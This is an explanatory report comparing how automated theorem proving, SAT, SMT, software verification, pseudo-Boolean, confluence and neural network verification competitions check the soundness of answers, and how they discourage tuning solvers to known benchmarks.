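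No prover failed the soundness tests run before the 2024 competition. Sutcliffe cites the reports on the 2021 and 2022 competitions for cases where the tests did expose unsound provers. He still calls such testing a weak assurance of soundness. It can only catch a bug that one of the test problems triggers, so a prover can be sound on a few thousand library problems and still give a wrong result on a user's problem.

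For most competition problems, other provers' results offer some protection against error. CASC normally leaves out problems that no system has solved, so at least one system has usually found a proof before the event. In 2024, however, the 500 problems in the first-order theorem division included 74 that only a prerelease of Vampire had solved. In the competition, Vampire solved 60 of these and the runner-up, E, solved 11. For those that E did not solve, Vampire's proof is the main evidence that the conjecture is a theorem, unless the problem's contributor already knew the answer.

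### What the 2026 checks cover

A small proof by the prover PyRes, which Taprogge, Sariyanto and Steen, in *A light-weight proof checker for TSTP refutations*, use as an example, has roughly this form when shortened:

1. Conjecture: no object both has property p and lacks it.
2. Negated conjecture, from 1: some object both has p and lacks it.
3. From 2: s both has p and lacks it.
4. From 3: s has p.
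5. From 3: s lacks p.
6. From 4 and 5: false.

Each line of a real proof file also includes the rule that produced it and its relation to its "parents", the lines it came from. A line may follow logically from its parents, negate its parent, or only preserve satisfiability, as line 3 does by naming the unknown object.

In 2026 the organisers used a program called TPTP4X to check that a proof was in the TPTP language, and another called GDV to check its structure. Sutcliffe lists the structural requirements:

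- Every line has its own name, and no line depends on itself, even indirectly.
- The proof starts from formulas in the problem and ends at the conjecture or, for a proof by contradiction, at "false".
- Each step lists exactly the parents it uses, and the proof contains no irrelevant steps.
- If the proof makes a temporary assumption, it later discharges it, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

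The requirement to list a formula's exact parents was new that year. Before that, a prover could list extra formulas as parents, and readers had to guess which ones mattered.

A proof can meet all these requirements and still be wrong. Suppose the only axiom is that a has property p, and the conjecture is that b has it. A faulty prover negates the conjecture to get "b lacks p" and then derives "false" from this and the axiom. The names are unique, there is no cycle, both leaves come from the problem and the last line is "false", but the last step doesn't follow. GDV can also check the logic of each step, but CASC uses it only to check structure.

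### Proofs that hide their steps

A prover could also pass a structural check by printing a single step, with all the relevant axioms and the negated conjecture as parents and "false" as the result. This step is correct if the conjecture is a theorem, but anyone who wants to check it has to prove the theorem again.

CASC's rules have long required steps to be "reasonably fine-grained", and in 2026 the organisers began to measure this. They define a proof's granularity as the largest number of parents in any of its steps, and a prover's granularity as the average over the problems it solved with a proof. The figure doesn't directly affect the ranking, but the panel considers the number of parents when deciding whether a proof is acceptable.

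A proof step can have many parents without leaving anything out. One proof from the 2024 competition had a step with 636 parents. It came from a family of provers whose main inference rule combines many clauses at once, so the step may accurately record what the program did, though it would still be hard for anyone else to check.

A low granularity doesn't guarantee small steps either. In the PyRes example, a prover could jump from line 2 to line 6, and that step would have only one parent. Many hard theorems in algebra need only a few axioms, so a prover could compress a very long argument into one step and still have a low granularity. The measure detects this kind of compression mainly on problems where the proof needs many axioms.

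Some provers pass parts of a problem to another program. Under the 2026 rules, their proofs "should graft in subproofs from external systems", so that the other program's argument appears in full rather than as one unexplained step.

A panel of three researchers who are not competing makes the final decision on what counts as an acceptable solution. Entrants send in sample solutions beforehand, and the panel helps to judge these and the winners' solutions after the event. In 2011 and 2013, a winner whose proofs were "significantly worse than the samples provided" lost its place. Under the 2026 rules, the organisers revise the ranking if they find unacceptable solutions before the report comes out. The SAT Competition, by contrast, has become stricter and now disqualifies a solver for one wrong certificate. It can do this because its checkers apply a published definition. Whether a theorem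 prover's proof is "reasonably fine-grained" is a matter of judgement, so disqualifying the prover over it would be hard to defend.

### Why the steps themselves are hard to check

People have often suggested a verified track for CASC, in which a solution would count only if an independent program approved it. Sutcliffe says that CASC has not tried one because developers do not commonly use an adequate format for proofs or models. He proposes gradually requiring solutions to be in an agreed language, follow an agreed format, have a correct structure, concern the given problem and, finally, be logically correct. For 2025 he planned to check proofs against the first three requirements and leave logical checking for later.

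Checking every step is difficult partly because CASC's entrants reason in so many ways. In 2026, E used superposition, which replaces terms by equal ones while resolving clauses. Connect++ built proofs by connecting literals that contradict each other, and FindProof turned equations into rewriting rules. Most leading SAT solvers, by contrast, learn clauses by the same basic method, and two tests, RUP and RAT, cover nearly everything they do. Taprogge and colleagues note that researchers have proposed a shared set of rules for theorem provers' proofs, but that no current leading prover follows it in full. A checker that replays each step would need to support every prover's rules, including new ones that developers add between competitions.

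Skolemization, which provers use to remove "there exists" from statements, causes a different problem because its result doesn't follow from the original statement. For example, if the original says that for every number x there exists a larger number y, a prover replaces y with a new function of x and writes "f(x) is larger than x". The original doesn't define f, and if f(x) were x − 1, the new formula would be false. But if the original can be true, some choice of f makes the new formula true as well, which is enough for a proof by contradiction. RAT steps in DRAT are safe for the same reason.

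Mistakes in this step can be serious. If the prover replaced y with a fixed name c, even though y depends on x, it would get "c is larger than every number". This contradicts the fact that no number is larger than itself, and from a contradiction the prover could "prove" anything.

A checker can't verify Skolemization by testing whether the new formula follows from the old one, since it usually doesn't. GDV and Nörgler, the checker that Taprogge and colleagues presented in July 2026, instead repeat the Skolemization with a trusted tool and compare the results. To allow this, the proof has to show Skolemization as a separate step and name the new symbols. Many provers convert the whole problem into clauses in one recorded step without these details, and neither checker can verify such a step. If the details are missing, GDV tries to prove the old and new formulas from each other, but it doesn't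 reject the proof if this fails.

### Checking a proof with another prover

For ordinary steps, GDV and Nörgler ignore the original prover's rules. They take the parents of a step as axioms and the new formula as a conjecture, and call another theorem prover to prove it. This lets them check these steps from any prover, but it gives up much of what makes SAT proofs easy to check. An LRAT checker does no searching, whereas GDV and Nörgler start a new search for every step. If the step is correct, a suitable prover would eventually find a proof, but nobody can say how long that would take, and if the step is wrong, the search may go on forever.

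Nörgler can also run Mace4, a program that looks for a finite structure in which the parent formulas hold and the new formula fails. Finding one proves that the step is wrong. But some wrong steps fail only in infinite structures, which Mace4 can't find.

The trusted base also grows, because the checker's verdict depends on the prover it calls. Nörgler supports E and Vampire, which are both CASC entrants. A single step is usually far easier to prove than the whole theorem, so a bug in the prover is less likely to matter, but if Vampire is used to check a Vampire proof, the same bug could affect both the proof and the check.

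Taprogge and colleagues tested Nörgler on 1,976 proofs, 1,806 from Otter and 170 from PyRes. They chose these two provers because most other proofs in the public collection deviate from the standard format in various ways. With a ten-second limit, almost every version of Nörgler accepted 1,972 proofs and rejected the other four, as GDV did. The researchers then damaged the proofs at random, for instance by negating part of a formula, and kept 1,952 that GDV could no longer verify.

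| Programs that Nörgler called | Damaged proofs shown to be wrong, out of 1,952 |
|---|---|
| E | 1,845 |
| Vampire | 1,863 |
| E and Vampire, several steps at a time | 1,907 |
| E and Mace4 side by side, several steps at a time | 1,952 |

Nörgler accepted none of the damaged proofs, and the average check took well under half a second. These results are encouraging, but the conditions were easy. Otter is no longer under development, and the test left out the check of Skolemization because PyRes doesn't record enough detail for it. Random damage is also easier to spot than a mistake in a subtle rule or a deliberately planted one.

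GDV also accepted two tiny, deliberately false proofs. One has "false" as its conjecture and derives "false" from it. A proof by contradiction may use the negation of the conjecture but not the conjecture itself, and GDV did not check for this. The other starts from the axiom "true", adds "not true" with a label that marks it as a negation, and derives a contradiction from the two. GDV confirmed that the new line was the negation of its parent, but it didn't check that the parent was the conjecture, which is the only formula that may be negated. A prover could have used the same trick to "prove" any conjecture. Both gaps were in the structural part of the check, the part CASC relies on, and GDV's maintainers have since closed them.

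Developers could avoid calling an untrusted prover by having their own provers write far more detailed proofs. *Verified Vampire Proofs* (2025) describes how Vampire was adapted so that outside software with a small trusted core can check its output. Taprogge and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of programming and slows proof output. Other tools combine the two approaches by proving each step again with a prover that writes a certificate for it, then assembling the certificates into one formal proof.

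### ProoVer, a contest for the checkers

CASC couldn't yet rely on a proof checker, so Julie Cailler and Simon Guilloud organised a competition to improve proof checkers. *The ProoVer Competition* (Cailler and Guilloud, 2025) lists "Trust ATP [automated theorem proving] proofs" as the first reason for holding it. ProoVer-2026 took place alongside CASC on 27 July 2026. Entrants submitted checkers, which had to distinguish valid proofs from what the announcement, *ProoVer-2026* (2026), calls "evil" proofs, which contain deliberate errors.

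The ProoVer organisers kept the logic simple by using only first-order proofs by contradiction, in which each Skolemization step introduced one new symbol and identified the variable it replaced. A checker had to verify the Skolemization steps itself and confirm that the axioms matched those in the problem file and that the proof negated the conjecture correctly. For other steps, it could call an outside prover, but only with the step and its parents. It was not allowed to prove the whole conjecture again as a safety check. Otherwise, it could have ignored the proof and accepted a flawed argument because the theorem was true.

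The announcement also warned that the rules would not fully define a correct proof. Entrants had to work out the edge cases from the format's documentation and general principles. This tested whether developers could foresee tricks, as GDV's developers had failed to do with the two false proofs. But it also meant that entrants and organisers could disagree about whether a proof was correct, which would be hard to accept in a competition that disqualified anyone for a mistake.

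Each checker had 30 seconds for each of 100 proofs, half of them valid. ProoVer published this scoring scheme:

| | Checker answers "good" | Checker answers "bad" | Checker gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Flawed proof | −10 | +2 | 0 |

A perfect checker would score 150 points, and one that accepted every proof would score −450. One false acceptance cancels the points from ten correctly accepted proofs. If a proof is valid with probability p, answering "good" earns 11p − 10 points on average and answering "bad" earns 2 − 3p. A checker should therefore accept a proof only if it is more than about 91% likely to be valid, reject it if that probability is below two thirds, and give up in between.

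The scheme strongly discourages false acceptance but does little to discourage false rejection. Because half the proofs are flawed, a checker that rejected all 100 without reading them would score 50 points. A checker that confirmed all 50 valid proofs and answered "unknown" on every flawed one would also score 50. When a checker can't verify a proof, "bad" is usually a better answer than "unknown". At CASC, where most proofs are presumably valid, a checker tuned this way would deny provers a lot of credit for valid proofs.

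TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) names GAPT, by Fabian Achammer, Martin Riener and Stefan Herzl, as the best proof checker. Another checker from Vienna, VaLeaDate, won an award as the most valuable benchmark contributor, according to FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026). ProoVer had asked participants to supply their own test proofs, both correct and "buggy". Neither announcement gives scores, so they don't show whether GAPT caught all the flawed proofs or just accepted fewer of them than its rivals. On the same day, Vampire won every CASC division with proofs that had passed the syntax and structure checks.

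## What do other solver competitions do when full proofs are out of reach?

Some competitions ask for partial evidence, or run separate rankings for solvers that can write full proofs. CASC requires every prover to print a proof, but nobody has to confirm each step. In the Single Query track of SMT-COMP, its main event, a solver prints one word per formula and no evidence.

### Known answers and majority votes at SMT-COMP

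SMT solvers decide whether conditions such as "x > 5", "y = x + 1" and "y < 4" can all hold at once. SMT-COMP, the competition for these solvers, ran an exhibition track for proofs in 2022. The 2026 rules by Winterer and colleagues don't include that track, and none of the five tracks they list requires a proof.

The rules give no reason, but the variety of reasoning is an obvious obstacle, as at CASC. An SMT proof mixes propositional steps with steps about arithmetic, arrays and other data, and a compulsory proof format would probably exclude many current solvers. The certificates that Philipp's AI agents added to z3 suggest that this obstacle is shrinking, at least for formulas from program verification.

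In the meantime, the organisers mainly check solvers' results against known answers. Many formulas in the competition's library are already known to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and a solver that contradicts a known answer has made an error. Within a division (a group of related logics), a solver with even one error ranks below every solver without errors, including those that solved very few formulas.

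The overall ranking also penalises errors. A solver that solves n of a division's N formulas without error earns (n/N)<sup>2</sup>, and one that makes any error gets −2. The organisers multiply both scores by the logarithm of N, so that large divisions count for somewhat more. They chose the penalty so that developers would still risk entering new techniques. A solver that can handle every formula in a division gains on average from entering if its chance of making an error is below one third, and one that can handle only half of them gains if that chance is below one ninth.

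The rules are much weaker for formulas of unknown status. If a solver falsely reports "unsatisfiable" for one of them and no rival settles it, the false answer counts as correct. If a rival reports "satisfiable", and neither solver has made an error on the formulas of known status, the organisers remove the formula from the results. The rival then gets no credit for its correct answer, and the faulty solver gets no penalty. Dominik Winterer, who chairs the 2026 competition, has run large testing campaigns to find unsound answers in SMT solvers.

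Two smaller tracks do ask for evidence. In the Model-Validation track, a solver must give a value for every variable and a definition for every function that the formula leaves open. The program Dolmen checks whether these make the formula true. The track covers only formulas without "for every" or "there exists", and its divisions for arrays and non-linear arithmetic are still experimental.

In the Unsat-Core track, a solver picks out a set of conditions that contradict each other, called a core. If the example above had a fourth condition, "z > y", the solver could leave it out, because the other three are contradictory by themselves. The solver scores one point for each condition it leaves out. A core makes the problem smaller, but someone still has to show that it is unsatisfiable, so the organisers give it to other solvers that made no errors in the same division of the Single Query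 track. They accept the core if more of these solvers answer "unsatisfiable" than "satisfiable". This vote could be wrong because the solvers may share code or mistakes, and if none of them can settle the core, it remains unconfirmed.

### Witnesses for software at SV-COMP

SV-COMP's entrants report whether a program has or violates a given property. In most categories they also have to write a witness, a file meant to help another tool, called a validator, reach the same verdict.

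A violation witness describes how to reach the bug, such as the input values and branches that lead to it. A correctness witness lists invariants, which are statements that hold every time the program reaches a certain point. For example, if a loop starts with x and y at 0 and adds 1 to x and 2 to y on each pass, a verifier can support the claim that y is never odd with the invariant y = 2x. A validator must then confirm that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies that y is even.

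A witness like this is nearly a complete proof. However, a verifier may also supply invariants that are true but too weak to complete the proof, and the validator then has to find the rest of the argument. The newest witness format lets a verifier state that no further facts are needed to show that each pass through the loop preserves an invariant. According to Beyer and Strejček, this feature came too late for the 2026 competition to support it.

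The correct verdict for each SV-COMP program is on file beforehand, so the organisers can recognise wrong answers without any witness. The witness determines whether a correct answer earns points:

| Verifier's answer | Correct, witness confirmed | Correct, witness unconfirmed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program has the property | +2 | 0 | −32 |
| Program violates the property | +1 | 0 | −16 |

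For either answer, a verifier whose correct results are expected to be confirmed gains points on average only if it is more than about 94% likely to be right. The organisers reran Infer, a tool from an earlier edition, for comparison, and it scored −131,447 in one category.

One confirmation from any validator is enough. Validators have 90 seconds of processor time for a violation witness and five minutes for a correctness witness, compared with 15 minutes for the verifier. Until 2025, the limit for correctness witnesses was also 15 minutes. The organisers shortened it to encourage witnesses that make validation much easier than solving the original task.

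A tool's score can suffer when validators don't confirm its answers. In the largest category, where tools check whether a program can reach a forbidden function call, ESBMC-kind gave 9,729 correct answers and CPAchecker gave 8,418. But no validator confirmed 2,456 of ESBMC-kind's answers, compared with 365 of CPAchecker's, and CPAchecker won. The witness rule may well have decided the result, although the scores also depend on how the tasks are spread over subcategories.

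Many properties have no suitable witness format or validator yet. A verifier earns its two points without a correctness witness if it reports that a program handles memory safely or has no data races (two threads accessing the same memory without coordination). The same applies to programs with arrays or floating-point numbers in the reachability category. In these cases, the competition can only compare the verifier's answer with the verdict recorded for the program. That is enough for scoring, but someone who runs the verifier on a new program has no recorded verdict to compare against.

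Wrong answers also don't disqualify a verifier, whereas a single one disqualifies a solver in the SAT Competition. JBMC won the Java ranking in 2026 with 13 wrong proofs and one false alarm, and the newcomer iekke came third among the verifiers for concurrent programs with 22 wrong proofs and 44 false alarms.

### Testing the validators

Validators are complicated programs too, and several of them, including CPAchecker and UAutomizer, come from teams that also enter verifiers under the same name. Beyer and Strejček describe no rule against a validator confirming a witness from the verifier of the same name, so a single bug could cause both a false result and its confirmation.

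SV-COMP has ranked validators since 2023. In 2026 they processed 229,118 witnesses from the verifiers and 135 written by hand. Validation took 24 million runs and eight years of processor time, almost as much as the nine years for verification.

To score a validator, the organisers need to know which witnesses it should accept. They know this for handwritten witnesses and for those from a verifier that gave the wrong verdict, because a witness for a wrong verdict can't be right. For all others, they use the validators' own results as votes. If at least two validators reach a decision and at least 75% of these agree, the majority's decision becomes the expected result. Otherwise the witness doesn't count towards the score.

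A validator that confirmed everything would be right most of the time, since most witnesses are probably correct. To keep such a validator from scoring well, the organisers average the points for correct and faulty witnesses separately and give both averages the same weight. Suppose a category has 1,000 correct and five faulty correctness witnesses. Adding up the points would give this validator 2,000 − 160 = 1,840. With equal weights, its averages of +2 and −32 have a mean of −15, which multiplied by the 1,005 witnesses gives a score of about −15,000.

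The 135 handwritten witnesses give the most trustworthy results because no vote is involved. Witch decided 115 of the 117 violation witnesses without a mistake. MetaVal decided the most correctness witnesses, 16 of 18, but it confirmed a faulty one and came third, behind Mopsa with 12 and Goblint with 11.

Mistakes are rare on the large set as well. MetaVal decided 38,102 correctness witnesses for the reachability category and wrongly confirmed 17. CPAchecker wrongly rejected 131 of the violation witnesses in the newer formats. Beyer and Strejček warn that these counts are not completely objective because many of the expected results come from votes. If most validators make the same mistake, a validator that judges the witness correctly is marked wrong and loses up to 32 points.

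### Optional proofs in the Pseudo-Boolean Competition

The Pseudo-Boolean Competition's problems are narrow enough for full proofs, but most entrants don't produce them. The competition has a decision track, for finding any solution to a set of linear inequalities, and an optimisation track, for finding the best one. Each track also has a certified version, in which solvers write VeriPB proofs. In 2026, 47 solver versions registered for the ordinary decision track and 57 for the ordinary optimisation track, while eight registered for the certified tracks.

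A proof of optimality consists of a solution and a proof that no better one exists. Suppose a bag can hold a weight of 10, and three items weigh 5, 8 and 1 and are worth 5, 10 and 2. The second and third items fit and are worth 12 together. A better choice would be worth at least 13, so it would have to include the first item, because the other two are worth only 12, and the second item, because the first and third are worth only 7. But the first and second items together weigh 13, which is more than the bag can hold.

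Optimality proofs also require care in deleting constraints, although deletions are harmless in proofs of unsatisfiability. In the bag problem, a solver that deleted the weight limit could pack all three items and report a value of 17. By default, VeriPB therefore accepts the deletion of such a constraint only if the remaining ones imply it. The rules of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) let developers turn this check off, which can save a lot of time, but the proof must then end with a solution to the original problem.

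Solvers in the Pseudo-Boolean Competition wrote more than 5 terabytes of proofs, according to its presentation of the results (2026). Only 700 gigabytes came from runs that ended in "unsatisfiable" or "optimum found". A solver has to log its steps before it knows whether it will finish, so a run that reaches the time limit leaves a long file that proves nothing. Ten machines with 16 jobs each could have produced up to 8 gigabytes of proofs per second, more than the file server could handle. The organisers wrote a file system that compresses proofs in memory, which took the resources of three jobs on each machine.

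The results also show how little proofs can cost the solver. RoundingSat entered the decision track with and without proof logging:

| | Problems solved | "Unsatisfiable" answers | Of these, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoundingSat without proofs | 393 | 249 | |
| RoundingSat with proofs | 392 | 249 | 244 |
| Local-PB, the winner, without proofs | 399 | 244 | |

With proof logging, RoundingSat solved one fewer problem and its PAR-2 score was less than 1% worse. In the results of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2025), one version of RoundingSat solved three more optimisation problems with proofs than without, so differences this small are probably noise.

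The gap is larger in the optimisation track. In 2026, Local-PB reported final answers for 369 problems, while the best certified solver had 317 confirmed. Certification also changed the ranking. One version of RoundingSat led the certified track with 319 answers when unconfirmed ones counted. Excluding its 11 unconfirmed answers put it second, behind another version of the same solver.

Invalid proofs have milder consequences here than at the SAT Competition. If VeriPB finds a proof invalid, the solver drops out of the certified ranking but stays in the ordinary one, unless another solver's result shows that the answer is wrong. If the check runs out of time, the answer counts as uncertified. During the 2025 competition, the organisers raised the time limit for checking from five hours to ten.

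For solvers without proofs, the organisers compare answers. Since 2026 they have included every result in the competition's database by adding an imaginary entrant with the best known answer to each problem. This can expose a false "optimum found" even if no current solver finds a better answer, but it doesn't help with new problems. Comparison does find errors. In 2025 the organisers disqualified 6 of 67 solver versions, and the only ground for disqualification they mention is a wrong answer.

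The PB Competition has no certified version of its tracks for soft constraints, which a solution may violate for a penalty. In these tracks, it still warns readers not to rely on the answers "unsatisfiable" and "optimum found".

### Separate rankings for proofs in the Confluence Competition

The Confluence Competition is about rewriting, which means replacing expressions according to fixed rules. A set of rules is confluent if any two results from the same expression can be rewritten into a common one. The rules "a becomes b" and "a becomes c" are not confluent, since b and c can't change any further. Adding the rules "b becomes d" and "c becomes d" makes the set confluent, because b and c can now both be rewritten to d. As with first-order theorems, no program can determine for every set of rules whether it is confluent.

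According to the Confluence Competition's *CoCo 2026 Results* (2026), tools competed in eleven categories for different properties and kinds of rules. A separate "reliability" ranking orders tools by how many certified proofs they generate, and a "certification" ranking orders certifiers, the programs that check certificates, by how many they validate. CeTA came first among the certifiers and FORTify second. Researchers developed both in Isabelle and proved them correct.

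Ranking the certifiers gives their developers a reason to support more kinds of argument. But the ranking counts validated certificates, so a certifier that accepted every certificate would win. The competition can safely use this measure only because the leading certifiers have been proved sound.

The reliability ranking counts certified proofs without penalizing uncertified answers, so it doesn't measure reliability in the everyday sense either. A tool with 60 certified proofs and 40 uncertified answers would rank above one that certified all of its 50 answers. Certificates do change who wins, since FORT-h led the reliability ranking in 2026 but was not among the top three in the category for ordinary term rewriting, which CSI won. A tool can still win any of the eleven main categories without producing certificates.

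### Counterexamples for neural networks at VNN-COMP

At VNN-COMP, tools decide whether a neural network has a given property for every input in some region. A tool that answers "violated" must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it, but a tool that answers "verified" doesn't have to supply any evidence. Either answer earns 10 points if the organisers accept it, and a wrong answer loses 150. When tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the tool that answered "violated".

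Even a counterexample can be hard to judge, because computers round decimal numbers. Suppose a network's output must stay below 1 and its highest possible value is 0.99999, so the property holds. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, and with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input that produces 0.99999 would still have counted as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues point out that "verified" and the counterexample could then both be right under the rules. Since 2026, a counterexample overturns a rival's "verified" only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network with a fixed version of the software. A counterexample that relies on the 0.0001 tolerance still earns full points but doesn't overturn a rival's result.

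Most of the winner's results lack this kind of evidence. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, and 1,982 of these answers were "verified". A false "verified" answer is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Even tools that don't try to be sound can gain points under this scoring. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs it can find, and reports "verified" if these stay within the limits. It could miss a more extreme output, and its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". They gain points on average if they are right more than about 94% of the time. SobolBox's 2026 results included 204 such answers, and the organisers counted only two of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. It came twelfth of 13 because it solved few problems, not because of penalties.

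### Problems with planted answers

To catch false "verified" answers, organisers need problems with a counterexample that they know about but the tools are unlikely to find. A sound verifier may fail to settle such a problem, but it will never report "verified". SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems by the α,β-CROWN team, contains some of these. The usual way to search for counterexamples is projected gradient descent, which starts from an input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation, while staying within the permitted region. In the earlier research behind the benchmark, the designers chose an input and trained the network to get it wrong. They also trained the network to withstand such searches in the surrounding region, so that nothing nearby would lead a search to the planted input.

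This resembles CASC's tests with false theorems, but VNN-COMP apparently didn't use the planted answers in scoring in 2026, since Ladner and colleagues list using known answers as an idea for future editions. A tool that missed a planted counterexample would therefore have been penalised only if another tool found it.

Developers can also avoid SoundnessBench, because they choose which benchmarks their tools enter. SobolBox, the tool most likely to fail it, did not take part. Another weakness is that the team that planted the counterexamples also won the competition, and its members know which answers their own tool must not give.

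The organisers counted 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the regular track, 955 of them from Agate. Its developer blames a last-minute bug that garbled its printed counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one. These totals cover all 24 benchmarks and don't separate false "verified" answers from bad counterexamples, so they don't show how many errors SoundnessBench caught.

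Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, has known correct answers because its networks are built from logical formulas. Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables and turned each into a small network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The network's units are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. For the clause "a or b or c", a unit can compute 1 − a − b − c, which is positive only if all three variables are 0. One output reaches 1 only if every clause holds, and another rules out fractional inputs. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a tool that answers "verified" for a satisfiable formula is wrong. SobolBox did enter this benchmark. But these networks are tiny and artificial, so a tool can pass and still have bugs in the code for larger networks.

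Ordinary benchmarks often can't expose such errors, because designers remove problems with easy counterexamples to make the benchmarks harder. One team did this for an image benchmark with vision transformers and warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. In another image benchmark, the same team deliberately left in about 18% of problems with counterexamples.

Ladner and colleagues name proofs for "verified" answers as a long-term goal. For now, the evidence behind a claim that no solution, bug or counterexample exists varies widely between the five competitions, here from strongest to weakest:

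| Competition | Evidence for such a claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Boolean Competition, certified tracks | Full proof that VeriPB and the verified checker CakePB accept | Optional, and the 2026 winner of both main tracks wrote no proofs |
| Confluence Competition, reliability ranking | Certificate that a certifier accepts | Uncertified answers count fully in the eleven main categories |
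| SV-COMP | Verdict on file, plus invariants that at least one validator confirms | No witness needed for memory safety and several other properties |
| SMT-COMP | Known status, or no contradiction from a rival; for unsatisfiable cores, a vote among solvers | A false answer on a formula of unknown status carries no penalty |
| VNN-COMP | No valid counterexample from a rival | Tools can skip the benchmark with planted counterexamples |

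## How do competitions stop solvers from being tuned to the test?

A valid proof shows that a solver's answer is right, but not why the solver found it quickly. SAT solvers rely on heuristics, for instance to choose which variable to guess next. Developers tune these heuristics by running the solver on formulas from earlier competitions and keeping the changes that help. Some changes help only on those formulas, so a solver tuned this way can produce valid proofs and still rank higher than it would on new problems.

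Solvers are easiest to tune to satisfiable formulas, because a few lucky guesses can lead straight to a solution, whereas a refutation has to rule out every assignment. In their report on the 2018 SAT Competition, Heule and colleagues wrote that developers could tweak heuristics until a solver was "lucky" on many existing formulas. In a side contest that year, entrants could alter fewer than 1,000 characters of the solver Glucose, and the winning version solved 20 more satisfiable formulas than the original but only two more unsatisfiable ones. These formulas were new, so overfitting doesn't explain the gain, but developers could fit equally small changes to known formulas.

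A dishonest developer could store the answers in the solver. Biere and Heule (2019), in *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, know of no attempt to do this in the SAT Competition, and certificates make it very difficult because the solver would have to store the proofs as well. They think a milder version may happen by accident when developers choose a solver's settings to solve as many known formulas as possible, since the settings may in effect store good decisions for those formulas.

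### Twenty new formulas from every team

The SAT Competition discourages tuning mainly through a rule called "bring your own benchmarks", which requires each Main track team to submit 20 formulas that no earlier competition has used. At least ten of these must be formulas that MiniSat can't solve within a minute but the team's own solver can solve within an hour.

The organisers introduced the requirement in 2018 because they wanted to use only new formulas that year. They assembled 400, taking at most 20 from any contributor and dropping those that MiniSat could solve in ten minutes. When a contributor sent more than 20, the organisers sorted the formulas into medium, hard and very hard, using the running times of strong solvers from earlier competitions, and drew 20 at random, weighting the three groups equally.

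An all-new set prevents tuning to known formulas, but it consists of whatever contributors send. The 2018 set included formulas about Bitcoin and a golf-scheduling puzzle but lacked several of the usual application areas. Heule and colleagues acknowledged this as a fair criticism of their choice.

Later organisers mixed in some old formulas:

| Edition | Formulas not used before | Formulas from earlier competitions |
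|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 400 | 0 |
| 2023 | 306 | 94 |
| 2024 | 300 | 100 |
| 2025 | 300 | 100 |

The figures for 2023 come from the SAT Competition's results presentation for that year. In 2024, according to Heule and colleagues, only 195 of the unused formulas were new submissions, and the other 105 were left over from the two previous years. Codel and colleagues report 184 new and 116 left-over formulas for 2025. In both years the 100 old formulas came from the 2022 Anniversary Track, for which the organisers had gathered every formula from the main, application and crafted tracks of past competitions.

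Developers could therefore tune their solvers to the old formulas, which made up a quarter of each set. The 2025 winner solved 327 formulas and the runner-up 321, so an advantage on a few old formulas could have changed who won.

When submitting problems is voluntary, a competition may receive few of them. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition reported 18 submitters of solvers in 2026 but only three submitters of problems. Its organisers drew mostly on an archive of more than 20,000 decision problems and 15,000 optimisation problems, most of which developers could have used for tuning.

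### When contestants set the exam

The weakness of "bring your own benchmarks" is that a team can submit formulas of a kind that its solver handles unusually well. The rule even encourages this, because a team's own solver must be able to solve at least ten of its formulas within an hour.

The cap limits the damage, since 20 formulas out of 400 is only 5%. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition also accepts at most 5% from one submitter, and its *Benchmarks selection* (2026) reports that no submitter reached that limit in 2026. But 20 formulas is still a lot compared with the gap between the best solvers. In 2018 the Main track winner solved 231 and the runner-up 228. The rule is fair in that every team has the same opportunity, but a team that uses it cleverly may gain several places.

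A team could also submit many disguised copies of the same formula. Two formulas are isomorphic if renaming variables, reordering clauses or consistently swapping a variable with its negation turns one into the other. For example, "a or b" and "not a or b" become "c or not d" and "not c or not d" if c replaces a and "not d" replaces b. A solver that does well on one version will probably do well on the others too. In 2024 the organisers said they would ban isomorphic submissions from future competitions and provide a program to detect them. Teams would also have to state the source of any formula that was not their own. The SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* page for 2026 repeats the requirement for 20 new formulas but doesn't mention isomorphic ones.

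Iser and Gehm (2026), in *Efficient Identification of Isomorphic SAT Instances*, describe such a detector. It works in rounds:

1. Every literal starts with the same label, which is just a number.
2. The program computes a label for each clause from the labels of its literals.
3. It then gives each literal a new label, based on the clauses that contain it, its own old label and that of its negation.
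4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the labels no longer separate more variables, or until it reaches a limit of 31 rounds.
5. It sorts the final labels and condenses them into a single number.

The calculation doesn't use the names or order of the variables and clauses, so isomorphic formulas always get the same number. Formulas that aren't isomorphic occasionally get the same number too, so a match isn't proof of copying. Iser and Gehm plan to have the program output the renaming that turns one formula into the other, which would be a certificate that anyone could check.

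Iser and Gehm found many duplicate formulas in the early competitions. The 2004 industrial track had 323 formulas, but only 122 different ones. The 2016 Agile track, which used short time limits, had 5,000 formulas, but only 1,579 different ones. Recent main tracks had few duplicates. Iser and Gehm list four among the 400 formulas of 2022 and none in later main tracks.

The ban therefore deals with a problem that had already become small. It doesn't cover near copies, such as 20 timetables from the same generator with slightly different numbers of students. These are not isomorphic, but they may favour the same solver just as strongly.

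### Shuffling the clauses

Organisers can also disguise old formulas. In 2003 they randomly renamed the variables, reordered the clauses and swapped literals with their negations. Biere and Heule recount that shuffling a formula this way could completely change how long a solver took on it. The 2004 organisers ran solvers on original and shuffled versions of industrial formulas, and the solvers did worse on the shuffled ones.

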